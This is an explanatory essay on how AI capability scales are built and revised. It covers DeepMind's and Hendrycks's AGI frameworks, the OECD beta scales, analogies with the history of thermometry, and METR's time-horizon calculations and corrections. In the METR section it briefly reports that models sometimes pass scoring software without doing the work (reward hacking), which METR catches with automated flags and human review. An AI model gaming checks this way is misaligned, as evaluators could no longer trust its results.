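DeepMind has since built a benchmark to which this randomness is relevant. Its 544 prompts test whether models answer simple questions correctly every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). The OECD's rule that performance must be robust and reliable is similarly strict, but a benchmark that asks each question only once can't show whether a right answer was luck.

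Construct validity is hardest to achieve when a system has tools. If a system can search the internet, a test of its memory for historical events measures searching instead. Burnell and colleagues, who favour testing the whole system, would at least give the same tools to the people it is compared with. Hendrycks and colleagues treat search as a workaround that hides weak memory, and say the same of feeding a model a very long text in place of lasting memories. A product with a good search tool could therefore do well on memory in one profile and badly in the other.

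A small change in the software around an AI system can greatly affect its score. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

### The missing tests

The larger obstacle for DeepMind's framework was that many of the tests it required did not exist. Burnell and colleagues found good benchmarks for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but large gaps for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the better benchmarks were also public, so models might have been trained on them.

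DeepMind therefore launched a contest with Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions. Burnell and colleagues invited entrants to design tests for those four faculties and for executive functions, such as planning and impulse control. The prize fund was $200,000, with four grand prizes of $25,000 and ten smaller awards. Entries closed in April 2026 and the results came out on 1 June.

*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), an entrant's account, explains the premise that general benchmarks mix recall with reasoning, which makes it hard to tell whether a model has solved a new problem or matched it to its training data. Isolating a single faculty is difficult, though. A test of executive functions might ask models to schedule shifts, which requires planning, but a model could also fail because it misread the instructions or made an arithmetic mistake. Nobody could convert a score of 70 out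 of 100 into a human percentile until people had taken the same test.

One grand prize went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty, according to nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*. This opinion piece also repeats a complaint from the Hacker News forum that AI had plainly written another winning entry. The piece doesn't identify the entry or examine the test, and a test written by AI could still isolate the right faculty, so the complaint is weak evidence about the contest's quality.

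The contest addressed the first stage of the protocol. The second stage is probably more expensive, because it requires a large, representative group of adults to take tests of all ten faculties. The profiles in the 2026 paper describe three hypothetical systems.

Hendrycks and colleagues specified tasks but left the choice of test open, so their scale did not have to wait for new tests. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues treat success on a particular dataset as usually necessary but not sufficient, and recommend rephrasing questions to catch models that have memorised the answers. Their scale can therefore outlast any one benchmark. However, two graders may disagree, and a later score may be higher because the grader was more generous or used an easier test.

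### The scores so far

The OECD's experts rated AI between Level 2 and Level 3 across the nine scales. They finalised the ratings in November 2024, seven months before publication. As of December 2026, the ratings are two years old and a poor guide to what the leading systems can do.

Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. Each ability is worth 10 points, and their detailed results add up as follows:

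| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's total is 58% in one version of the paper and 57% on the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues. The lower figure looks like a correction. That version's summary table gives 5 points for working memory, but its detailed table gives 2 for text, 0 for sound, 1 for images and 1 for combining them, which adds up to 4. One point hardly matters for judging GPT-5, but someone who compared the two totals might think the model had got slightly worse.

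The scores for individual abilities are much more informative than the total. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. Ten of the 30 points it gained over GPT-4 came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Neither model could learn something one day and recall it the next, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI.

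The website's scores stop at GPT-5. AGI Society compared the claims about Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the years. It found strong results for reasoning, software engineering and computer use, but no direct evaluation of Astra on some other proposed dimensions of general intelligence, and high scores on the existing tests can't show how it would perform on those.

### Adding the scores up

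Even equal weights of 10% reflect a judgement about how to divide up the mind. If Hendrycks and colleagues had counted memory storage and memory retrieval as one ability, each would have had about half its present weight. The weights within each ability are also a matter of judgement. For example, recognising speech is worth 4 points and rhythm is worth 1.

GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so no weighting could put GPT-4 ahead, but the size of the improvement depends on the weights. If only knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning counted, GPT-4 would score 45% and GPT-5 90%. Both would score 23% if only memory storage, memory retrieval and speed counted.

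Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to averaging itself, because it lets strength in one ability make up for a complete lack of another. He replaces the average with a family of means. For *n* abilities with scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the mean with exponent *p* is

M_p = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

When *p* is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. The formula becomes the geometric mean at 0 (as a limit) and the harmonic mean at −1. A system with scores of 100 and 25 on two abilities gets 62.5 from the ordinary average, 50 from the geometric mean and 40 from the harmonic mean. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. Using the version of the scores that totals 58%, he gets 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

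The objection is sound, and Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept it. They warn that a system could score 90% while having a form of amnesia, and recommend publishing the profile along with the total. Fourati's replacement also has a weakness, because a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. He therefore substitutes a tiny positive number for each zero, and GPT-5's geometric mean of 16% depends on the number chosen. If its memory storage score were 1% instead of zero, the geometric mean would be 39%, though the model would hardly be more useful.

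Fourati also simulates a model that scores 30% on memory storage and matches GPT-5 on everything else. By his formula, the ordinary average rises only from 58% to 61%, while the geometric mean rises from 16% to 55%. How large a step towards AGI such a model would be depends on how much the other abilities rely on memory, which the formula doesn't measure.

Fourati supports his measure by noting that versions of GPT-5 scored 10–18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, which is closer to the model's 24% on that measure than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because the percentages have different units and a harder or easier set of puzzles would have changed how closely the scores matched.

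Burnell and colleagues give no total score, but they say that a system above the human median on all ten faculties would match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but few people are themselves above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. Human abilities tend to be correlated, which raises the share. With normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, it would be one in eleven.

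### Changing the people in the comparison

A percentile also depends on who else took the test. DeepMind changed the comparison group between its two scales, from adults with the relevant skill in Levels of AGI to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education in the 2026 framework. Burnell and colleagues want the sample to cover a wide range of human ability but consist of people with the knowledge that adults usually acquire through formal education.

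The choice of comparison group can greatly change a system's rating. Suppose that scores on a task are normally distributed in the 2026 sample, and that skilled people's scores have the same spread but a mean 1.5 standard deviations higher. A system that scores one standard deviation above the general mean outperforms 84% of the general sample but only 31% of the skilled people. It is well above the human median by the 2026 measure but falls short of the older scale's Competent level, which requires the 50th percentile among skilled people.

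Other scores on the same invented task convert as follows:

| Score, in standard deviations above the general mean | Percentile in the general sample | Percentile among skilled people | Performance standard met on the older ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50th | 7th | below Competent |
| 1 | 84th | 31st | below Competent |
| 1.5 | 93rd | 50th | Competent |
| 2.33 | 99th | 80th | Competent |
| 2.78 | 99.7th | 90th | Expert |

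A system at the 99th percentile of the general sample, the highest pattern that Burnell and colleagues describe, would still not be rated Expert. The general sample also gives little information near the top, because only about three out of 1,000 people would score above the Expert boundary. A few unusually good or bad participants could therefore move that boundary.

The size of the effect varies with the ability. For naming objects in a photograph, the two groups contain nearly the same people and would give similar results. For proving new theorems, most of the general sample would score zero, so a system that proved one modest result would rank near the top, level with one that had solved a famous problem. A sample of specialists is much more informative for abilities like this.

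The other two projects make looser comparisons. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with a "well-educated adult", but they didn't test a sample of such adults. They explain that 100% represents mastery of everything on their list, which is more than a college degree implies. GPT-5's score of 57% therefore doesn't mean that it outperforms 57% of any group of people. The OECD acknowledges that some of its scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, so the same level on two scales may stand for different standards. It defends using human abilities as a yardstick on the grounds that they change little over time. That is reasonable, but a scale can still shift if its makers change which humans they compare AI with.

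Evaluators can publish a system's raw scores along with the full distribution of human scores for each group they tested. Later readers who prefer a different comparison group can then work out the system's percentile in that group without testing it again, which they could not do from the original percentile alone.

### Using the OECD's scales before their revision

The OECD's reviewers also found problems that a new edition would have to fix. Some scales overlap, some abilities are missing, and the use of benchmarks is uneven. The scales don't account for several AI systems working together, and the beta had no regular process for updating the ratings.

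The OECD planned to develop an updating method during 2025 and make the first update at the beginning of 2026. It also planned to survey experts monthly from 2026 about capabilities that public benchmarks don't cover, and to start developing new tests for the missing levels in 2027. In July 2026, its page for the indicators still described the first full version as a future release.

OECD (2026), a paper on how exposed different occupations are to AI, already depends on the beta. It matches the nine capabilities with the requirements of each occupation to calculate an "AI Capability Gap", which is small when AI is close to meeting those requirements. The gap is smallest for routine information processing and administrative work, and largest for jobs that need judgement in context, understanding of other people and responsibility for complex decisions. The paper is meant to help governments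 think about work and education over the next five to ten years.

Revising the scales would affect these results. If the OECD moved a description from Level 3 to Level 4 of the social interaction scale, the gap for nurses or teachers could change even if neither AI nor their jobs had changed. Because the levels are ordinal, another equally valid numbering could also change the ranking of occupations by gap, especially where the gaps are close. Anyone using the index to plan training needs to know which edition of the scales it uses and when the ratings were made.

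## Saying what is provisional and why

The first version of a capability scale can hardly be final, because its makers need a scale before they can gather the evidence to justify one. For example, a team building a scale of skill in scientific research has to find out which tasks only the more capable AI systems can do before it can decide which tasks belong at Level 4. But it can't tell which systems are more capable at research until it has some kind of scale. The makers of the first thermometers had the same circular problem, and they solved it without ever finding a secure starting point.

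### How people learned to measure temperature

A mercury thermometer gives correct readings only if mercury expands evenly as it warms. Checking this means plotting the mercury's volume against the true temperature, which takes a thermometer one already trusts. A good theory of heat could predict how mercury expands, but physicists need a trustworthy thermometer to test the theory. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science at Cambridge, recalls in The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'* that this problem left him "completely stuck". His book *Inventing Temperature* (2004) grew out of it.

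Earlier philosophers known as conventionalists tried to avoid the circle by stipulating which procedure counts as measuring temperature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, this treats the choice as arbitrary and static, whereas scientists choose their standards based on evidence and later replace them with better ones. In what Chang calls *epistemic iteration*, scientists adopt an uncertain standard, do research with it, and use what they learn to correct it.

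Temperature measurement began with the sensation of hot and cold. People noticed that liquid in a glass tube rose when they felt warmer, and they built thermoscopes, which show such changes without numbers. Their only reason to trust a thermoscope was that it agreed with their senses, but they soon had reason to trust it over their senses. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, the first feels cold and the second warm, though the thermoscope gives a single reading. *Epistemic loops and measurement realism* (Isaac, 2019) adds the example of caves, which are warmer in summer than in winter but feel colder in summer.

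Thermometers put numbers on temperature. *An historical framework for psychiatric nosology* (Kendler, 2009) recounts how their makers spent two centuries checking air, alcohol, mercury and clay instruments against one another. The first makers had to assume that air expands evenly, and could not test this until they had other instruments.

Chang distinguishes two kinds of progress, according to the NYU lecture notes *Inventing Temperature*. *Enrichment* refines a standard without contradicting it, as when thermometers put numbers on the order that thermoscopes already showed. *Self-correction* changes the standard's content, as when people came to trust thermoscopes over the sensations that had justified them. AI scales have had at least one self-correction. METR assumed a steady link between task length and difficulty, much as thermometer makers assumed that fluids expand evenly with temperature.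 Nguyen and Fithian used METR's own results to correct that assumption.

The notes also contain a small case that shows the mechanism in numbers. Daniel Fahrenheit wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture of hot and cold fluids, but the vessel's own temperature affected the result. The vessel should have started at the temperature of the mixture, which was exactly what he didn't know. Chang suggests starting it halfway between the two fluids, measuring the mixture, setting the vessel to that reading and repeating the experiment. Say the fluids are at 20° and 80°, the mixture's true temperature is 40°, and the vessel accounts for a tenth of the total heat capacity. Then

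reading = 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × (starting temperature of the vessel)

A vessel that starts at 50° gives successive readings of 41°, 40.1° and 40.01°. The error shrinks tenfold each time, but only because the same rule applies at every step and the mixture has one true temperature, 40°. Chang admits that epistemic iteration has no such rule for getting from one stage to the next. Whether there is a true value to approach depends on the subject.

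### Whether there is a quantity underneath

Kendler raised this worry about psychiatry, whose diagnostic manual has changed its categories over several editions. Temperature is a single, clearly defined quantity, and two thermometers can easily be checked against each other. Psychiatric disorders look different from genetic, social and clinical points of view, so he expects "wobbly iterations" at best. Revision would make no progress if rival schools took turns rewriting the manual to suit themselves. Kendler writes that iteration can reach the right answer from any starting point, provided each revision is an improvement, but he concedes in a footnote that it won't correct a radically wrong classification.

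General intelligence is probably more like a psychiatric diagnosis than like temperature. It may even be what the philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt call a "Ballung" concept, whose scope is fuzzy and varies with context. Their examples include poverty and race, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains no single number can represent without losing some meaning. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes a similar argument about AGI. DeepMind's levels rate performance and breadth, Hendrycks and colleagues compare a profile of abilities with an educated adult's, and the ARC-AGI puzzles test how efficiently a system learns something new. If the argument is right, these are three different quantities, and better data will not make their results agree.

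Isaac proposes two signs that scientists are measuring something stable in the world. The first is precision, when repeated measurements come closer together. The second is convergence, when methods that rest on different assumptions give the same value. For example, Jean Perrin estimated the number of particles in a mole of a substance from the jittering of tiny grains in a fluid, and Robert Millikan got a similar figure from the electric charge on drops of oil. Early estimates had two or three significant figures, and by 2014 physicists had more than nine. They could not have gained that precision by redefining their terms, because the distance between two numbers doesn't depend on anyone's choice of categories.

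Ladders lack this protection. If AI systems begin to pass Level 4 while failing Level 3, the author can rewrite both descriptions and restore the order without learning anything about AI. Isaac doesn't count putting things in order as measurement, partly because people can always rescue a classification by redrawing its boundaries. Numerical measurements can also mislead when they agree with one another but no longer reflect reality. In *Escape from Zanzibar*, Isaac calls a set of such measurements a "Zanzibar". AI benchmarks could become one if companies trained their models for the same kinds of test.

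Some evidence on convergence for AI comes from a January 2026 note on the limitations of METR's time horizon paper, written by one of the paper's main authors. When METR applied the method to other fields, horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. This suggests that software and mathematics share something stable enough to measure, but it counts against a single time horizon for all work. The objection is therefore much stronger against a scale of general intelligence than against a scale of one kind of work.

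When psychiatrists invited Chang to speak, he told them that shifting categories are acceptable as long as each revision builds on what people learned from the last, and that there may be several good ways to classify the same things. Some starting points are dead ends, as making gold was for the alchemists, and researchers then have to start again somewhere else. No one designing an AGI scale can rule this out in advance, so the assumption that there is a single quantity to measure is also provisional.

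### Six reasons for a provisional label

Authors call a scale provisional for at least six reasons, and evidence can remove only some of them.

| Reason | Wording in a scale's own documents | What would remove the reason |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is in dispute | Burnell and colleagues: "many debates that remain unsettled" | a narrower claim, and evidence that the chosen abilities predict success at real tasks |
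| The upper levels have no tests | OECD: "such tests do not yet exist for many areas" | tests of those levels, with results for both AI and people |
| Human baselines are missing | METR: "most of the longer tasks don't have baselines" | timed human attempts at those tasks |
| Ratings age before publication | OECD: ratings "reflect the state of the art at that time" | new ratings, but only until AI improves again |
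| The author wants outside comment | OECD: "an invitation for feedback" | a closing date and published replies |
| The author wants freedom to change course | OECD: "greater consistency – or intentional differentiation – as needed" | a rule about what the author may change |

Four of the six wordings come from the OECD, which uses the word "beta" for all four reasons. So a reader who learns that the OECD has a new test for creativity can't tell how much closer the scales are to leaving beta.

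Disputes about the concept of AGI are the hardest to settle with evidence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* compares AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, which mix description with approval, so that people can agree about all the facts and still disagree about how to use the word. But authors can make part of the dispute testable. Burnell and colleagues hypothesise that a system with a serious weakness in any of their ten faculties will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. A system that managed all such tasks despite very poor metacognition would be a reason to drop metacognition from the list. If a system was strong in all ten faculties but kept failing at ordinary work, that would suggest the list is incomplete.

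Where tests for the upper levels are missing, somebody has to write them and then check that systems which pass the Level 4 tests nearly always pass the Level 3 tests. If they don't, the levels are in the wrong order.

Baselines need a similar check. METR has estimated the human time for some tasks instead of measuring it. According to the January note, adding random noise to the human times barely changed the results. Even errors that vary with task length would have little effect on the doubling time, because the longest tasks take about 10,000 times as long as the shortest. But if METR has consistently over- or underestimated the long tasks, it could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. Measuring human performance may not help much if the baseline is poor. Romero and colleagues list common faults, including small samples of whoever was easy to recruit, different questions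 for people and AI, and no statement of uncertainty.

The faster AI improves, the sooner ratings go out of date. According to the January note, time horizons have risen about sixfold in nine months since March 2025. At that pace, they would rise fourfold in seven months, which was the delay before the OECD's ratings were published. The only lasting remedy is to update ratings on a timetable, and the OECD has made a systematic updating protocol a condition of its first full version.

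An invitation to comment doesn't guarantee useful comments. In the OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, posted on a European Commission website, the indicators team asked for benchmarks, evaluations and pilot projects. The three public comments, from February 2026, are about health care, the slow pace of public institutions and the effect of AI on people's own skills. None of the commenters disputed a level or offered a benchmark, though experts may have written to the team privately. The OECD also answered early feedback from computer scientists and policymakers in its technical report, so later critics can respond to those answers.

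An author may call part of a scale provisional to stay free to change it, and no evidence can remove that reason. The OECD's wording on human baselines would let it either compare AI with the same group of people on every scale or deliberately keep the groups different. OpenAI left itself at least as much room by calling its five levels a work in progress. Neither statement specifies a finding that would require a change.

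### Invitation or excuse

Chang's account supports publishing early, because nobody has a firm foundation to start from and an author who waits for one will never publish. Outsiders also can't correct a scale they haven't seen. Some readers do repeat a scale's qualifications when they report on it. CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills* reports that the ratings rest partly on expert judgement. It also explains that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, got no higher than Level 3 for language because it made things up and had little ability to keep learning.

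A provisional scale may also be good enough for many purposes. For example, people can discuss whether AI is nearer Level 2 or Level 3 without an exact boundary between them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that capability indicators are useful for continuing assessment and a shared vocabulary. It advises against treating them as trip wires for automatic responses, and observes that no single capability milestone has changed policy dramatically.

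The objection to calling a scale provisional is that the label can help its author deflect criticism. When a critic shows that a level is badly drawn, the author can reply that the scale is only a beta, while other people go on using the ratings. The OECD describes its indicators as a beta and, in the same chapter, as particularly valuable for carrying out the European Union's AI Act. It also says they let policymakers check technology leaders' claims about progress, and its 2026 measure of how exposed occupations are to AI depends on them. Each such use makes the scale harder to revise, so a provisional boundary could become permanent simply because too much depends on it.

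Authors may also gain from leaving a definition open. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that whoever defines AGI decides when people can say it has arrived, which can move company valuations and trigger regulation. A company's interest in the result makes its criterion less independent, though not necessarily wrong. The paper therefore recommends asking who wrote a definition, who benefits from it, who certifies the results and who may revise it.

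The critics are right about one-word labels. The defence works better when the author separates the firm parts of a scale from the doubtful ones, as the METR note does. The note gives little importance to whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. It stands by the long-run trend, in which horizons double every six to seven months, and by the forecast that they will reach a month of human work (167 hours) in 2030.

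Readers can hold him to that, and they have reason to, because his own figures show a sixfold rise in nine months, while doubling every six to seven months would have produced less than a threefold rise. The recent figures are very uncertain, though. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

### Writing a useful label

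A label that invites correction needs five pieces of information:

1. **The provisional part.** The author says whether the concept, the level boundaries, the tasks, the human baseline or the statistical method may change, and which parts will stay as they are.
2. **The evidence that would change it.** Kendler would allow a revision only on convincing evidence that it works better than the old version by standards agreed beforehand. For a capability scale, these could be how often independent raters agree and how well a system's level predicts its results on new tasks.
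3. **The review date.** The label also needs a consequence if the date passes without a review.
4. **Who decides.** Readers need the names of the people responsible and any stake they have in the results.
5. **What happens to old results.** The author says whether earlier ratings will stand, lapse or get a new score.

Here is a label for an invented ladder that rates AI systems on bookkeeping:

> **Bookkeeping Ladder 0.4, 1 December 2026.** This ladder rates how much of a small firm's bookkeeping an AI system can do without help. That concept and the tasks for Levels 1 to 3 are not under review. The boundary of Level 3 is provisional because it is the median score of 14 bookkeepers from one firm. Levels 4 and 5 are provisional because they have only descriptions, written by six accountants, and no tests yet. The publishers will test 60 bookkeepers from at least ten firms, and if the new median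 differs from the old one by more than five points, it will become the boundary. They will also write tests for Level 4 and try them on at least 20 systems that pass. If more than one in ten of these systems fail Level 3, the publishers will merge the two levels. The review is due on 1 June 2027, or 30 days after any system passes 95% of the Level 3 tasks, if that is sooner. If no review appears by 1 September 2027, Levels 4 and 5 lapse and nobody should cite them. A panel of five will make the decisions. Their names and employers are on the ladder's website, and none of them works for, or owns shares in, a company whose systems the ladder rates. The panel will publish its votes and answer every comment that arrives by 1 May 2027. Every rating keeps its version number. The publishers store each system's answers, will score them again under any new boundary, and will show both ratings.

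The five-point rule allows for chance. If bookkeepers' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and are roughly normally distributed, the median of a random sample of 14 has a standard error of about five points, so a smaller difference could easily be due to chance. With 60 people, the standard error falls to about 2.4 points. The larger sample also includes more firms, which matters because people who work together may share training and habits.

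Suppose a system scores 72 and is rated Level 3 because the boundary is 70. If a new median raises the boundary to 76, the same answers put the system at Level 2. Anyone who looks up the system will find both ratings and see that the boundary moved. The publishers can no longer dismiss a critic who tests 60 bookkeepers and finds a median of 76, because they have already said what they would do with that result.

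## Revising a measured scale: METR's time horizon

Between March 2025 and November 2026, METR kept the basic idea of its time horizon but revised the tasks, the human completion times, the testing software, the statistics and the range over which it trusts the results. It also published a study of how much its figures depend on choices it could reasonably have made differently.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

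To measure how long its tasks take people, METR pays contractors to attempt them as quickly as possible, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people succeed, in 40 and 90 minutes, the length is √(40 × 90) = 60 minutes, whereas the ordinary average would be 65. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limitations, METR estimates that ordinary averages would make the times about 25% longer. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length, sometimes with an expert's help.

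METR then tries the AI model on a small development set, chooses a scaffold and fixes failures unrelated to ability. Next, it runs the model on the main set, usually six or eight times per task, and software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Models sometimes satisfy the scoring software without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious attempts, and several people review them and correct the scores. According to METR, testing one model typically takes at least one or two weeks.

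The next step is to fit a curve that relates success to task length. This is the equation from the first section, rewritten with logarithms:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

As before, *t* is the task's length, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is the steepness of the curve. METR chooses the *h* and *β* that maximise

Σ w [S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)]

The sum is over all tasks, where *S* is the share of attempts at a task that the system passed and *w* is the task's weight. METR groups similar tasks into about 80 families and gives each task in a family of *n* tasks a weight of 1/√n, so 16 versions of one puzzle count as much as four unrelated tasks.

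Because the sum is made of logarithms, a confident wrong prediction lowers it sharply. If the curve gives a 90% chance of success and the system fails, the attempt adds log(0.1), or −2.3, to the sum. If the curve gives 99.9%, the attempt adds −6.9. A few failures on easy tasks can therefore change the shape of the whole curve.

The horizon for any success rate *p* is h(1/p − 1)^(1/β). At 50% this is simply *h*, and at 80% it is

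h(1/4)^(1/β)

Suppose an AI system attempts two tasks ten times each, passing a 30-minute task eight times and an 8-hour task twice. Success rates of 80% and 20% are equally far from 50%, so the 50% horizon is halfway between the two lengths on a logarithmic scale, at √(30 × 480) = 120 minutes. The odds of success fall from 4 to 1 at 30 minutes to even at 120 minutes, a fourfold drop for a fourfold increase in length, so *β* is 1. On this curve, the system has a 67% chance of passing a 1-hour task, because 1/(1 + 60/120) = 0.67. Its 80% horizon is 120 × 1/4 = 30 minutes, which matches the result on the shorter task.

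The curve for GPT-5 was flatter. METR first reported time horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to a forum user's copy of the figures in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). (METR's later comparison gives 2 hours 18 minutes at 50%.) The first two figures imply a *β* of about 0.8. With that slope, GPT-5 would pass about 66% of 1-hour tasks and 26% of 8-hour tasks.

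The formula also gives GPT-5 a 99% horizon of about half a minute, but METR doesn't publish horizons at that level. The January note estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. Even then, if 2% of the tasks were broken, every model's 99% horizon could come out as zero.

METR calculates confidence intervals with the bootstrap. A program draws task families at random, then tasks within them, then attempts at those tasks, allowing repeats each time, and fits the curve again. After many rounds, the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. The interval mainly shows how much the result might have differed if METR had chosen other tasks of the same kind.

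### What the figure does not mean

A model with a 2-hour horizon may always succeed at some 2-hour tasks and always fail at others, rather than having an even chance at each. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The model passed about a third of them on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

An 8-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the system can do an employee's work for a day. METR's contractors start each task without knowing its background, as a new hire or freelancer would. An experienced employee who already knows the project may need far less time. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because they are self-contained and software can check whether they were done successfully. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a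 whole.

The January note also says that some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, particularly when mistakes are serious and hard to spot. It adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the work people can delegate, because a better system might need help half as often, but each problem would probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

Task length is a poor guide to difficulty in some kinds of work. The note puts the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for making coffee at only about 2 minutes. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it, although price should roughly reflect the hours an engineer would need. The note's author could not explain this result.

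METR also restricts what counts as a long task. A thousand separate 1-hour mathematics problems still count as 1-hour tasks, because many people or many copies of an AI system could divide them up. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated program, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

### The first version and its replacement

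METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because it was unclear what rising benchmark scores meant for real work. The paper used about 170 tasks. According to the January note, writing tasks and timing people were both very expensive, so the team did as little work as it could while still getting a sufficiently robust result. Because it mainly wanted the long-run rate of improvement, it hardly mattered whether GPT-2, a model from 2019, had a horizon of half a second or 3 seconds.

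This was a sensible way to save effort in March 2025, but a year later it made the scale poor for comparing two leading models. As METR explained in its February 2026 progress report, most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people 8 hours or less. When models began to pass most of them, METR needed longer tasks.

Time Horizon 1.1, published in January 2026, had 228 tasks. METR added 73 and removed 15. All the additions came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that METR had used in part for the original paper. The added tasks had passed METR's quality checks since then. METR also changed 53 of the tasks it kept, giving 27 a new definition, 13 a new human time and 13 both. That left only 102 of the 228 tasks unchanged.

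In the revision, the number of tasks that take people at least 8 hours rose from 14 to 31, but the number of these with measured human times fell from six (43%) to five (16%). METR extended the scale upwards mostly by estimating how long people would need.

The longer tasks narrowed the confidence intervals. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimated time horizon. However, the bootstrap treats every task length as exact, so the narrower interval reflects the greater number of tasks but leaves out any error in the estimated task times. The upper part of the scale now depended more heavily on those estimated times.

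METR also replaced Vivaria, the testing software it had developed in 2023, with Inspect, a widely used open-source program from the UK AI Security Institute.

METR acknowledged that it had no strict rule for selecting tasks and that the new ones probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. The two versions therefore measured slightly different quantities, even though both used the same definition and gave results in minutes. METR considered the new collection better overall and accepted the difference, but concluded that it needed to define more carefully the range of work its tasks were supposed to represent.

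### The correction of 3 March

Five weeks later, METR changed its figures again, this time to correct the error that had made its curves too shallow. Its software had not been maximising the sum described above. For each model, it had been maximising

C × Σ w [S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)] − β²

with *C* set to 10. Statisticians often add a penalty like β² to stop a model from fitting accidents in the data, a technique called regularization. Here the penalty pulled the slope towards zero, and a curve with zero slope would mean that a task's length made no difference to the chance of success.

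A strong model passes most of the tasks, so its curve falls to 50% near the top of the range, and flattening the curve moves that point to longer tasks. Flattening a weak model's curve moves the point to shorter tasks. The penalty made little difference to models in the middle, which is probably why nobody noticed it while the leading models were there. By March 2026 the leading models were near the top, so the correction shortened their 50% horizons by up to 20%. The error had also made most 80% horizons too short, especially those of older models.

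The penalty is still in the software, but METR raised *C* to 100,000, which makes it too small to matter.

### How much the other choices matter

After finding one error, METR looked for other parts of the analysis that might have a large effect. Its March 2026 study concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon and was the most sensitive to such choices. The study produced these 50% horizons for the model:

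| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard calculation | 11 h 59 min |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | roughly 10 to 11 h |
| All attempts at tasks under 15 minutes counted as passes | 9 h |
| The same slope for every model | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the correction for errors | 5 h 20 min |

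(The range for capped lengths applies METR's typical reduction for recent models. The same-slope figure is worked back from METR's corrected result.)

The 9-hour result is the strangest, because METR got a shorter horizon by improving the model's scores. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, which should almost never happen under the standard curve. Fitting the curve to such failures flattens it, which can lengthen a model's published 50% horizon. When METR replaced the failures with passes, the curve became steeper and the 50% horizon fell by 3 hours, although the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours.

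METR tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve. Some allowed a small chance of failure on even the easiest tasks, and others replaced the fixed formula with a curve that followed the data more closely. The resulting time horizons for Opus 4.6 differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. To compare the methods, METR left out one family of tasks at a time and checked how well each fitted curve predicted the missing results. A curve with the same slope for every model predicted them best. On this evidence, a figure a little over 8 hours is at least as well supported as the published 12, because estimating a separate slope for each model seems to add more noise than information.

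Leaving out the public tasks made the largest difference of any single change. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private so that companies can't train models on them, but the other 34 are public. Excluding these changed the 50% horizon by no more than 5–10% for most models, but lowered it by 40% for Opus 4.6.

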